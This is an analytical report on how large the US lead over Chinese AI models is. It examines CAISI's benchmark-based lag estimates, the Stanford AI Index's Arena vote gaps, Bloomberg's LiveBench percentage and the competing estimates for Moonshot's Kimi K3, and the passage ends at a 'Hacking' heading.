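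| Strongest US models in the results | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 |
| US model at the same overall level | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 |
| Overall lag | About 8 months | About 6 months |

CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro equal to GPT-5, and GLM-5.2 equal to GPT-5.2, which was released four months after GPT-5. But the two Chinese models scored about the same on most of the tests they both took. GLM-5.2 scored two points lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro on PortBench, one or two points higher on SWE-Bench Verified and the two science tests, and between one point lower and two points higher in mathematics. Its only clear gain was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where it scored 39 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32. These differences seem too small to represent four months of progress, so the new mix of tests probably explains part of the shorter lag.

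It is unclear whether dropping ARC-AGI-2 made the estimated Chinese lag longer or shorter. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored far below GPT-5.5 on it, but the lag depends on how older US models scored. If GPT-5 did even worse on the puzzles than DeepSeek V4 Pro, removing them made the lag longer. Settling this would require refitting the May results without ARC-AGI-2.

ExploitBench, the new benchmark, tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent of the available points, GPT-5.5 41 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57 per cent. CAISI's May chart compared the most capable "publicly released" models. In July, CAISI dropped those words and included Mythos Preview, which has restricted access. This widened the gap in scores but had little effect on the estimated six-month lag, which is based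 on GLM-5.2 matching the much older GPT-5.2.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a newer Chinese rival, the day before CAISI published the assessment on 17 July. The figure still appears to be CAISI's latest overall estimate. CAISI's next published test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only hacking.

### Can a rival's government be a fair tester?

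CAISI works for the government of one of the two countries it compares, and senior officials have openly shown an interest in the result. On the release of the September 2025 evaluation, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered the evaluations, and CAISI's duties include assessing what the announcement calls "adversary" AI. The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, warned that the centre "likely has its own political agenda".

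A political motive does not make the measurements wrong, and several of CAISI's findings do not fit Lutnick's message. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. It also used a prompt supplied by Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 in mathematics, although it could have made the model look worse by leaving the prompt out. Scores without the prompt were 5 to 10 per cent lower.

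CAISI also says it committed to the DeepSeek V4 Pro test suite in advance, so it could not drop tests on which the model did well. It could still have chosen kinds of test on which Chinese models were already known to be weak, and it had known since September 2025 that DeepSeek's models did worst in software and cybersecurity. But there are good reasons to include both areas, because they matter to a government concerned with security and to companies that want models to do long pieces of work.

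Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provides a partial outside check on CAISI's estimates, though it is a close partner of CAISI and measures only hacking. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) repeats its July estimate that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, and adds that the gap has broadly held since. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity is at the short end of that range. If CAISI had tilted its hacking tests against Chinese models, its estimate of the lag should have been longer than the British one.

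### Tests that nobody else can run

Outsiders cannot repeat a test without its tasks. In a Hacker News discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a commenter called ollin described two ways to read the May results. One is that DeepSeek tuned its model to public tests, so it did worse on the private ones. The less charitable one is that the US government found that US models do best on tests only it can run. Outsiders can check the widest of the three gaps, which is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, but not the PortBench result. The commenter mistakenly took CTF-Archive-Diamond to be private.

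Keeping the tasks unpublished also protects against some developers better than others. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached the American ones through cloud services, so it sent its private tasks to outside servers only when it tested American models. A US company that kept and used those tasks could gain an advantage in the next round of tests. There is no sign that any has done so, but a Chinese critic could fairly ask what prevents it.

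CAISI could address much of this without publishing the tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing each model's result on every question instead of only its total. Analysts can use such data to find faulty questions and to check whether a test measures the intended skill or something else, such as contamination. If CAISI released results for each PortBench task, identified only by number, outsiders could also recalculate the lag with different weights or a two-parameter model.

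One of the May scores needs this kind of check more than the others. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and used the statistical model to estimate its results on the rest. This can work well if the tasks CAISI ran are a fair sample, because other models' results show how hard the missing ones are. But the estimate assumes that the same tasks are hard for DeepSeek V4 Pro as for other models. It was also the only hacking score that CAISI reported for the model in May, and the July report repeats it without a margin of error. A moderate error would matter little, since DeepSeek V4 Pro would still have been behind Opus 4.6 even at 42 per cent instead of 32.

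### Agent software and token budgets

In the software and hacking tests, a program called a scaffold gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns the results. The choice of scaffold can affect scores as much as the choice of model. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-Bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites an analysis that found differences of up to 30 points for a single model on the same benchmark.

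CAISI gives every model the same simple agent, which is even-handed in one sense, but a model may do worse with an unfamiliar agent than with the one its developer built for it. On SWE-Bench Verified, where DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 were seven points apart, a different agent could easily have changed their order. The 34-point gap on PortBench is larger than any of these effects, although PortBench is a different test and may be more sensitive to the choice of agent.

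CAISI also limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can read and write on each task. It counts each token the model writes as one unit and each distinct token it reads as 0.23, then adds 0.02 for every token of input, including text the model rereads. A model that writes 300,000 tokens and reads 400,000 distinct ones, with rereading bringing its total input to 10 million, uses 592,000 units. That is over the limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified but under the limit of one million for PortBench. A model that needs many attempts will reach the limit sooner. If it is also cheap, its users might be willing to pay for more attempts than CAISI allows.

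CAISI checked its setup of DeepSeek V4 Pro by reproducing DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond. It did the same for GLM-5.2, on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test. These checks rule out a badly configured model, which is a real risk when a tester runs downloaded weights on its own machines. They provide little evidence about the agent tests, because GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions and needs no agent. When Epoch AI ran GPQA itself, it also found that most developers' reported scores on the test hold up. Reproducing a developer's score on a long software or hacking task would better check the tests that produce the large gaps.

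### Whether the gap is widening

The US line climbs faster than the Chinese line on CAISI's May chart, which The Decoder reported as a widening gap. The Decoder contrasted this with the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap had stayed roughly constant. In its text, CAISI makes a weaker claim than the chart suggests, saying only that the US tends to lead by roughly eight months. CFR thought the gap "may" be widening.

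CAISI's capability scores cover 35 models, but the slope of each trend line is based on far fewer. According to the July report, a line uses only models that beat every earlier model from the same country, starting with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model with reasoning. Based on CAISI's published evaluations up to May, about five Chinese models could qualify: DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528, V3.1 and V4 Pro, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The chart may include a few more.

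With only five models, the last one, DeepSeek V4 Pro, strongly affects the trend line, especially because it came out more than five months after Kimi K2 Thinking. If it had scored 200 points higher, level with Opus 4.6 and in line with the results on DeepSeek's chosen tests, the trend line would rise about 12 points a month faster. That difference is more than a fifth of the rate at which US scores rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Much of the apparent divergence could therefore depend on how CAISI tested a single model.

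The capability scores can also be unreliable when few models are tested. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 combinations of benchmarks, models and statistical methods. They found that the methods fast enough for large benchmarks can rank models unreliably when the set of models is small or unevenly spread. *Model or Scaffold?* cites their warning that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate the properties of individual questions well, and CAISI has only 35. CAISI's one-parameter statistical model is less exposed to this problem than a two-parameter one because it estimates one property of each task instead of two.

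In July CAISI added shaded bands showing the range of plausible straight trend lines for each country. The bands are an improvement, but each describes only one country's trend. To show that the gap is growing, CAISI would need a margin of error for the difference between the two slopes, calculated on a fixed set of tests. Until then, the evidence that the gap is growing is weak, and the six-month lag CAISI found for GLM-5.2 suggests, if anything, that it is shrinking.

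## Stanford's AI Index: votes and percentage gaps

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) called the gap between US and Chinese models "effectively closed", based mainly on human votes rather than tests like CAISI's. The technical chapter of its *AI Index Report 2026* compares scores from March 2026 on the voting website Arena. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 per cent.

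In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, as Rogelberg reported in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (2026). By February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was five points behind OpenAI's o1, with 1,400 against 1,405. Stanford HAI says the two countries' models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, although a US model leads in every dated pair of scores in the chapter. The gap in those scores grew from five points to 39 in the year after February 2025.

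Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* gave a larger gap for February 2025 than the 2026 edition does. The best US model, from Google, scored 1,385 points and the best Chinese model scored 1,362, a gap of 23 points or 1.7 per cent, down from 9.26 per cent in January 2024. The 2026 edition uses scores with "style control", which corrects for the effect of an answer's length and formatting on voters. The 2025 edition mentions no such correction, which probably explains most of the difference between the two editions. The gap was wider in March 2026 than in February 2025 by either edition's figures.

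### How votes become points

A visitor to Arena types a question or request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Counting each model's wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method familiar from sports rankings, as Singh, Nan and colleagues explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). It gives the AI models the ratings that best fit all the votes. For two models A and B, the ratings imply that

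A's expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B) / 400))

As in chess ratings, every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a 120-point lead doubles them. If model A is 120 points above model B, and B is 120 above model C, A should beat C with odds of four to one, or in 80 per cent of votes, even if nobody has compared A and C directly.

Under the formula, a 39-point lead means that Claude Opus 4.6 should win about 56 per cent of its comparisons with Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, counting a tie as half a win.

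| Date and edition | Best US score | Best Chinese score | Gap in points | Expected US share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 (2026 edition) | 1,322 | below 1,000 | more than 322 | more than 86% |
| February 2025 (2025 edition) | 1,385 | 1,362 | 23 | 53% |
| February 2025 (2026 edition) | 1,405 | 1,400 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 (2026 edition) | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 56% |

A 56 per cent win rate is a small but probably real lead. Stanford HAI notes that the margins of error of many top models overlap. But the 15 best models spanned only about 46 points and included only one Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview.

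CAISI's scale converts points to odds in the same way, but its points describe the odds that a model solves a task, while Arena's describe the odds that a person prefers the model's answer.

### Why 2.7 per cent could just as well be 8.4

The 2.7 per cent is 39 divided by the Chinese model's score of 1,464. That score depends on where Arena puts the zero of its scale, which is arbitrary. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, published by LMArena, as Arena was then called, says the site multiplies its raw results by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they look like chess ratings. LMArena calls this "a purely cosmetic transformation".

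Without the added 1,000, the two models would have 503 and 464 points. The gap would still be 39 points and Claude Opus 4.6 would still win 56 per cent of votes, but its lead would be 8.4 per cent. If Arena had added 2,000 instead, the lead would be 1.6 per cent. Percentages of temperatures have the same problem. 20°C is twice 10°C, but in Fahrenheit they are 68 and 50 degrees.

The percentage also falls when every model improves equally. A lead of 39 points is 3.9 per cent over a model with 1,000 points but 2.7 per cent over a model with 1,464, although the expected wins are identical. This explains only a little of the fall since 2023, most of which came from a smaller gap in points. But it makes even comparisons between Arena percentages from different years slightly inaccurate. Comparing points or expected wins avoids the problem.

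### Why strong models look alike to voters

Many of the requests people type into a chatbot are easy for any leading model. If both answers are good, the vote depends more on taste or luck than on which model is stronger.

The 39-point gap in the AI Index could be consistent with a much larger gap on difficult work, though the votes alone do not show that one exists. Suppose two models split the votes evenly on 80 per cent of prompts, and the stronger model wins four votes out of five on the remaining, harder 20 per cent. It then wins 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56 per cent of all votes, which is a lead of about 40 rating points. On the hard prompts alone, its lead would be about 240 points.

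The measured lead also depends on whether voters can tell which answer is better. A visitor who asks for a proof or medical advice may not know which answer is right. If voters in the example recognise the better answer to a hard prompt only half the time and otherwise guess, the stronger model wins 65 per cent of the hard votes instead of 80. Its overall share falls to 53 per cent, and its lead to about 21 points.

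Voters who cannot judge an answer's content may judge it by its appearance. Stanford HAI lists the order of the answers, their length and their style as possible sources of bias, and warns that the answer voters prefer may not be the correct one. Style control removes some of the effect of length and formatting, but it can't make up for what voters don't know, such as whether a long calculation is correct.

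Votes on chat answers are also a poor measure of performance on long tasks, where Chinese models did worst in CAISI's tests. China Daily quotes Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, as calling Chinese models broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic capabilities, but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. Both sides' figures would make sense if Chinese models are closer to the frontier in conversation than in long technical work.

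### Thirty-nine points in months

Stanford HAI doesn't publish a lag in months, but its dated scores allow a rough estimate. Arena also compresses the gaps between older and newer US models, so the top US score rises slowly, and a small gap in points can represent a long lag.

| Period | Rise in the best US score | Points a month | Lag equal to 39 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to February 2025 | 1,322 to 1,405 | 4.0 | 10 months |
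| February 2025 to March 2026 | 1,405 to 1,503 | 7.5 | 5 months |
| Whole period | 1,322 to 1,503 | 5.3 | 7 months |

The recent rate is the best one to use for a gap measured in March 2026, and it gives a lag of about five months. The slower rate before February 2025 partly reflects GPT-4's unusual early lead, which also lengthened Epoch AI's average lag.

Comparing release dates gives a similar answer. In the chapter's ranking of the top 15 models, the oldest US models above Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, date from November 2025. GPT-5.1, released on 12 November, ranked a little below Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview. US models therefore first passed the Chinese model's level that month, about four months before the AI Index took its scores. An error of a few points could shift that date, since so many models have nearly the same score.

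The gap that Stanford HAI calls effectively closed still corresponds to four or five months of American progress. CAISI's estimate is longer, at eight months, but the two findings are much closer than their wording suggests. Part of the remaining difference comes from the choice of Chinese model. CAISI's published evaluations cover models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, while the AI Index's Chinese leader came from ByteDance. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5, had 1,454 points in March, 49 below Claude Opus 4.6, which is a gap of six and a half months at the recent rate.

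These conversions assume that an Arena point was worth the same in 2023 as in 2026. This is doubtful, because the voters, their prompts and the opposing models have all changed. The choice of period alone can double the estimated lag.

### Private tests and published scores

Arena's scores also depend on how developers use the site. Singh and colleagues studied two million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model at once and published only one version's score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models also compete on Arena.

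The highest of several similar scores is probably a lucky one, as with the leaders of Epoch AI's index. A developer that tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes the best score therefore gets too high a rating. If the versions differ, the developer can also pick the one voters like best, which may not be the most capable.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Nine models from other companies and laboratories ranked between those two versions. The 38-point difference is almost exactly the gap between the US and China in March 2026.

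Arena's *Our Response* disputes much of this. It correctly points out that the margins of error for the identical models overlapped, so their 17-point difference was ordinary noise. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because noise of that size is what makes it worthwhile to enter several versions and keep the best score.

Arena's better argument is that the advantage fades, because people keep voting after a model's release and new votes correct a lucky start. By Arena's calculation, a developer that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and less as more votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but the figures in their paper conflict, with about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve, so the size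 of the gain depends entirely on how wide the researchers made the curve. That objection seems right, and the experiments on the real site are better evidence.

Even 11 points matter when the whole gap is 39. They equal about a month and a half of US progress at the recent rate, and are more than twice the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and o1 in February 2025. Arena promised to mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 more votes had come in, but only for models whose developers had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

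Arena also says that its rules for testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024 and apply to every developer, and that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison replied that this doesn't address the main problem, which is that developers can still use the scores to choose which version to release, and the public never sees the others.

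Access to votes and prompts was uneven too. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Such data can help a developer train a model to answer in a style that Arena's voters like. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain on Arena may be much smaller.

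Most of the known advantages went to large US companies. If they distorted the comparison between the countries in early 2025, they probably made the US lead look too large, which would make DeepSeek-R1's near-tie with o1 more impressive. Their effect on the 2.7 per cent gap is harder to judge, because the study ends in April 2025, before Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview existed, and because ByteDance could have tested private versions under the same rules.

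### Where Bloomberg's 3 per cent comes from

In October 2026 several news outlets reported that the US lead had fallen to 3 per cent. The figure is close enough to Stanford's 2.7 per cent to look like an update. China Daily printed both in one article and credited the 3 per cent to Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, but did not name the test behind it.

The test was LiveBench, which scores models on questions, puzzles and other tasks. According to *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 in September, and the best model, from Anthropic, scored 83.4. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8 per cent of either score. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth in the world, and three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

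Bloomberg Intelligence has reported the same gap several times. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* puts it at 6 per cent for June 2026, 9 per cent for May, and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous 12 months. The analyst Robert Lea argues that the trend casts doubt on how long the US can keep its technological lead.

A percentage gap means more on LiveBench than on Arena, because a LiveBench score of zero means the model got nothing right. But the maximum score is 100, and near the top a small difference in scores can be a larger difference in reliability. The Anthropic model lost 16.6 points and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash lost 18.9. V4.1 Flash therefore scored 3 per cent lower but lost 14 per cent more points.

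The maximum is a bigger problem for trends. Suppose Chinese models reach each US score exactly six months later, and the odds of a correct answer triple every six months in both countries.

| Time | Best US score | Best Chinese score | Gap as a share of the US score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.0 | 50.0 | 33% | 6 months |
| After 6 months | 90.0 | 75.0 | 17% | 6 months |
| After 12 months | 96.4 | 90.0 | 7% | 6 months |
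| After 18 months | 98.8 | 96.4 | 2% | 6 months |

The percentage gap almost disappears although China has gained no time at all. Both countries have simply run out of test.

Something like this probably happened on older benchmarks. Stanford HAI compared the best US and Chinese models on four tests at the end of 2023 and again at the end of 2024:

| Test | Gap at the end of 2023 | Gap at the end of 2024 |
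|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 17.5 points | 0.3 points |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 24.3 points | 1.6 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 31.6 points | 3.7 points |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 13.5 points | 8.1 points |

The gap shrank least on MMMU, where the best model of 2024 still scored only 78 per cent. That left room for scores to differ, but Chinese models may also have been weaker at reading images. Comparing two American models isolates the effect of difficulty better. Stanford HAI reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about one percentage point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version.

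Some coverage treats these test gaps and the Arena percentage as one series. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) describes a fall from "17.5-31.6 percentage points in May 2023" to 2.7 per cent. The earlier figures are from the end of 2023 and leave out the 13.5-point gap on MMMU. They are also differences in the percentage of correct answers, while the 2.7 per cent is a share of an Arena rating, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless.

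The top LiveBench scores were still below the maximum in September 2026, so the maximum is unlikely to explain the whole fall in the gap from 15 per cent to 3. If the best US score had been 83.4 all along, the best Chinese score would have risen from about 71 to 81, which would be real progress relative to the US. The US score was probably lower at first, so the actual rise is less certain, but Chinese models do appear to have gained ground on this test.

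The percentage gaps don't show how much time Chinese models gained. To work that out, an analyst would need the date on which a US model first scored 81.1 on the same set of questions. The Next Web links the drop to 6 per cent in June to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had reached the top of a ranking for coding agents. CAISI put the same model about six months behind in July, but the matching sixes are a coincidence, because a 6 per cent gap could be two months or a year at a different rate of progress. The 3 per cent figure was also soon out of date. Lea cautioned that such rankings change, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 five weeks after the note appeared.

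## Kimi K3: one model, several different lags

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. By the end of July, some commentators had placed it level with the best American models, others a few weeks behind, and others half a year behind. They were all judging the same model at the same time, so most of the disagreement comes from how they measured the gap.

### The case that China had caught up

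Axios relied on results from the voting site Arena when it claimed that the American lead was gone. Voters there preferred Kimi K3 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding (building the part of a website or app that users see). Kimi K3 also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking, and it cost 40 per cent less.

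Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, went nearly as far in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that the conventional gap of six to eight months had narrowed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

Moonshot AI was more modest in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). It said the model's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and listed a "noticeable gap in user experience" among its limitations.

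An estimate in weeks could come from the release dates. Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before Kimi K3, and Fable 5 37 days before. If Kimi K3 is better than Opus 4.8 but worse than Fable 5, it seems to be five to seven weeks behind. This holds only if no US model released before Opus 4.8 was better than Kimi K3, and the two main indices differ on whether one was.

### Thirty-five benchmarks chosen by Moonshot

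Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The wins are spread unevenly across Moonshot's four categories. "Agent work" here means tasks in which a model takes many steps and uses tools, such as searching the web or filling in spreadsheets.

| Category | Benchmarks | Wins over Opus 4.8 | Wins over GPT-5.6 Sol | Wins over Fable 5 |
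|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Agent work | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision | 12 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| **All** | **35** | **30** | **19** | **12** |

Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 54 per cent of the listed benchmarks. If the four categories counted equally, the figure would be 46 per cent, because Kimi K3 did worst in the category with the fewest benchmarks.

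scaling01 lists what is missing. There are no tests of hacking, biology or chemistry, none with very long documents, no serious mathematics and nothing on how efficiently the model reasons. Vision and agent work supply 24 of the 35 results. scaling01 concludes that Kimi K3's coding is comparable to that of current US frontier models, but that the list can't show that it is better overall than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

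Counting wins also doesn't show how large they were. Six of Kimi K3's 12 wins over Fable 5 were by a point or less, including one of 34.8 to 34.7 on a spreadsheet test. Fable 5 won by almost ten points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines. The 35 results come from 30 tests, because five tests appear both with and without tools. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, built three of the tests.

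Test settings affected some of the close results. On BrowseComp, a web-search test, Kimi K3 scored 91.2 with software that condensed its earlier work as it went, and 90.4 without it. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 90.4, so one of the 19 wins depends on that software. Some of Fable 5's results may be too low, because Opus 4.8 answered requests that Fable 5 refused. Agent software made little difference on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, where Kimi K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own program and 67.3 with the one used for the public ranking.

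### The Artificial Analysis index: one to three months

Artificial Analysis (2026), an outside tester, reached much the same ranking. It gave Kimi K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations on a scale from 0 to 100. The Decoder lists Fable 5 at 60, GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Opus 4.8 at 56.

Since Kimi K3's score lies between those of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, scaling01 calculates a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months (37 to 49 days). Trend lines through each country's frontier models give a longer lag of 2.9 months, because earlier Chinese models were further behind.

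The lag on this index had recently been longer. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match a score that some closed model had already reached. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. By the same measure, Kimi K3 was 1.2 months behind, so the lag on the index shrank by about two-thirds in a month.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index: four to six months

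The lag was much longer on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI had not yet published a score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary one from Epoch AI's first test results and some of Moonshot's own. The score was 155.5, between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. That put the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 months when estimated from trend lines.

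The forecast also depends on the index. If the trend lines continue, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI.

In its data of 1 September, Epoch AI gave Kimi K3 a score of 157.3. That is almost two points above the preliminary figure but still between the scores of the same two US models, so the estimated lag is still 4.4 to 5.3 months.

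A larger error could change the range. The 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. At the low end, the first US model with a higher score would be GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, a lag of seven months. At the high end, it would be GPT-5.5 Pro, from 23 April, a lag of under three months. Even the shorter lag is longer than the 1.2 to 1.6 months on the other index. This calculation treats the US scores as exact.

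On 15 July, China's best model on the ECI was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, with 153.6 points, and a US model had first beaten that score seven months earlier. The next day, Kimi K3 cut the lag to 4.4 months. That is a large drop for one day, but it fits the usual sawtooth pattern.

### Why the two indices disagree

scaling01 blames the Artificial Analysis index's choice of tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of its weighting, and Kimi K3 is good at both. The index therefore correlates well with what users notice, and scaling01 would call it a measure of everyday usefulness, not of general capability.

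Artificial Analysis also sets its weights by hand, so a test counts for the same share of the index even when the leading models all score about the same on it. For example, all six models in Moonshot's table score between 91 and 94 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, so it is little help in telling which is strongest. Harder tests on which their scores still differ have more influence on the ECI.

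The index's upper limit of 100 is another cause, but probably a small one here, because 57 points is still well below it. Going from 57 to 60 raises the ratio of points won to points lost by 13 per cent, while going from 90 to 93 raises it by almost half. The limit can't affect the range of 1.2 to 1.6 months, which depends only on the order of the models and their release dates. It can affect the trend lines, so scaling01 fitted curves that flatten towards the limit. Even after correcting for the limit, Moonshot AI and Z.ai's recent progress on the index was unusually fast.

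Another of scaling01's calculations helps estimate how much the choice of tests favours Kimi K3. Using models with scores on both indices, scaling01 estimated that 57 points on the Artificial Analysis index typically correspond to about 158.3 on the ECI. Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score was almost three points lower than that, which suggested that the Artificial Analysis tests suited it unusually well. But its September score was only one point lower, which is equivalent to less than a month of US progress at the recent pace. Both figures have wide margins of error, so the effect could be larger.

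In fact the two indices place Kimi K3 in nearly the same spot. It scores one point more than Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index and 0.4 points less on the ECI. They differ more about when a US model first reached that level:

| US models counted | First US model above Kimi K3 | Lag on 16 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Fable 5, 9 June | 1.2 months |
| ECI without OpenAI's "Pro" versions | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 2.8 months |
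| ECI with "Pro" versions | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 4.4 months |

About half of the difference comes from GPT-5.5, which scored slightly above Kimi K3 on the ECI but slightly below it on the Artificial Analysis index. The other half comes from GPT-5.4 Pro. The "Pro" versions appear to be missing from the Artificial Analysis comparison. In that comparison, no US model older than Fable 5 scored above Kimi K3.

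This also weakens the argument from Opus 4.8. By the ECI's September scores, Opus 4.8 was 2.8 months behind GPT-5.4 Pro when Anthropic released it, so a Chinese model that matches Anthropic's recent flagship has not necessarily matched the US frontier of the same date.

### Coding and office work

Kimi K3 had its best results in coding. It topped Arena's front-end ranking and, according to scaling01, matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write fast code for AI chips. That skill saves time and money in AI research. In Moonshot's table, Kimi K3 led all the US models on SWE Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, with 42 per cent against 40 for Opus 4.8 and 35 for Fable 5.

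Kimi K3 ranked first on Arena for front-end code, but The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* points out that it placed considerably lower in the site's overall text ranking. Axios cited both rankings but reported a win over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only in the front-end one. The front-end votes measure which pages people like, and making pages people like is only part of a software engineer's job.

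Training for public tests can't explain all of Kimi K3's success, because it also did well on a private one. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model scored 1,543 on AA-Briefcase, second only to Fable 5's 1,574. In this test, models produce spreadsheets and other office documents from thousands of input files. But Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

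Kimi K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task over the whole Artificial Analysis index, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis also found that it answered 46 per cent of factual questions correctly, up from 33 per cent for its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, but that its hallucination rate rose from 39 to 51 per cent.

### Mathematics

According to scaling01, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 Pro was seven months old, so Kimi K3 lagged by more than seven months on this test.

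Moonshot's list does not show this. Its only dedicated mathematics test is MathVision, which uses problems with pictures. Kimi K3 scored 94.3 per cent on it, Fable 5 94.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol 95.8. The test was so easy for all three that it could not have shown a large gap.

### Hacking

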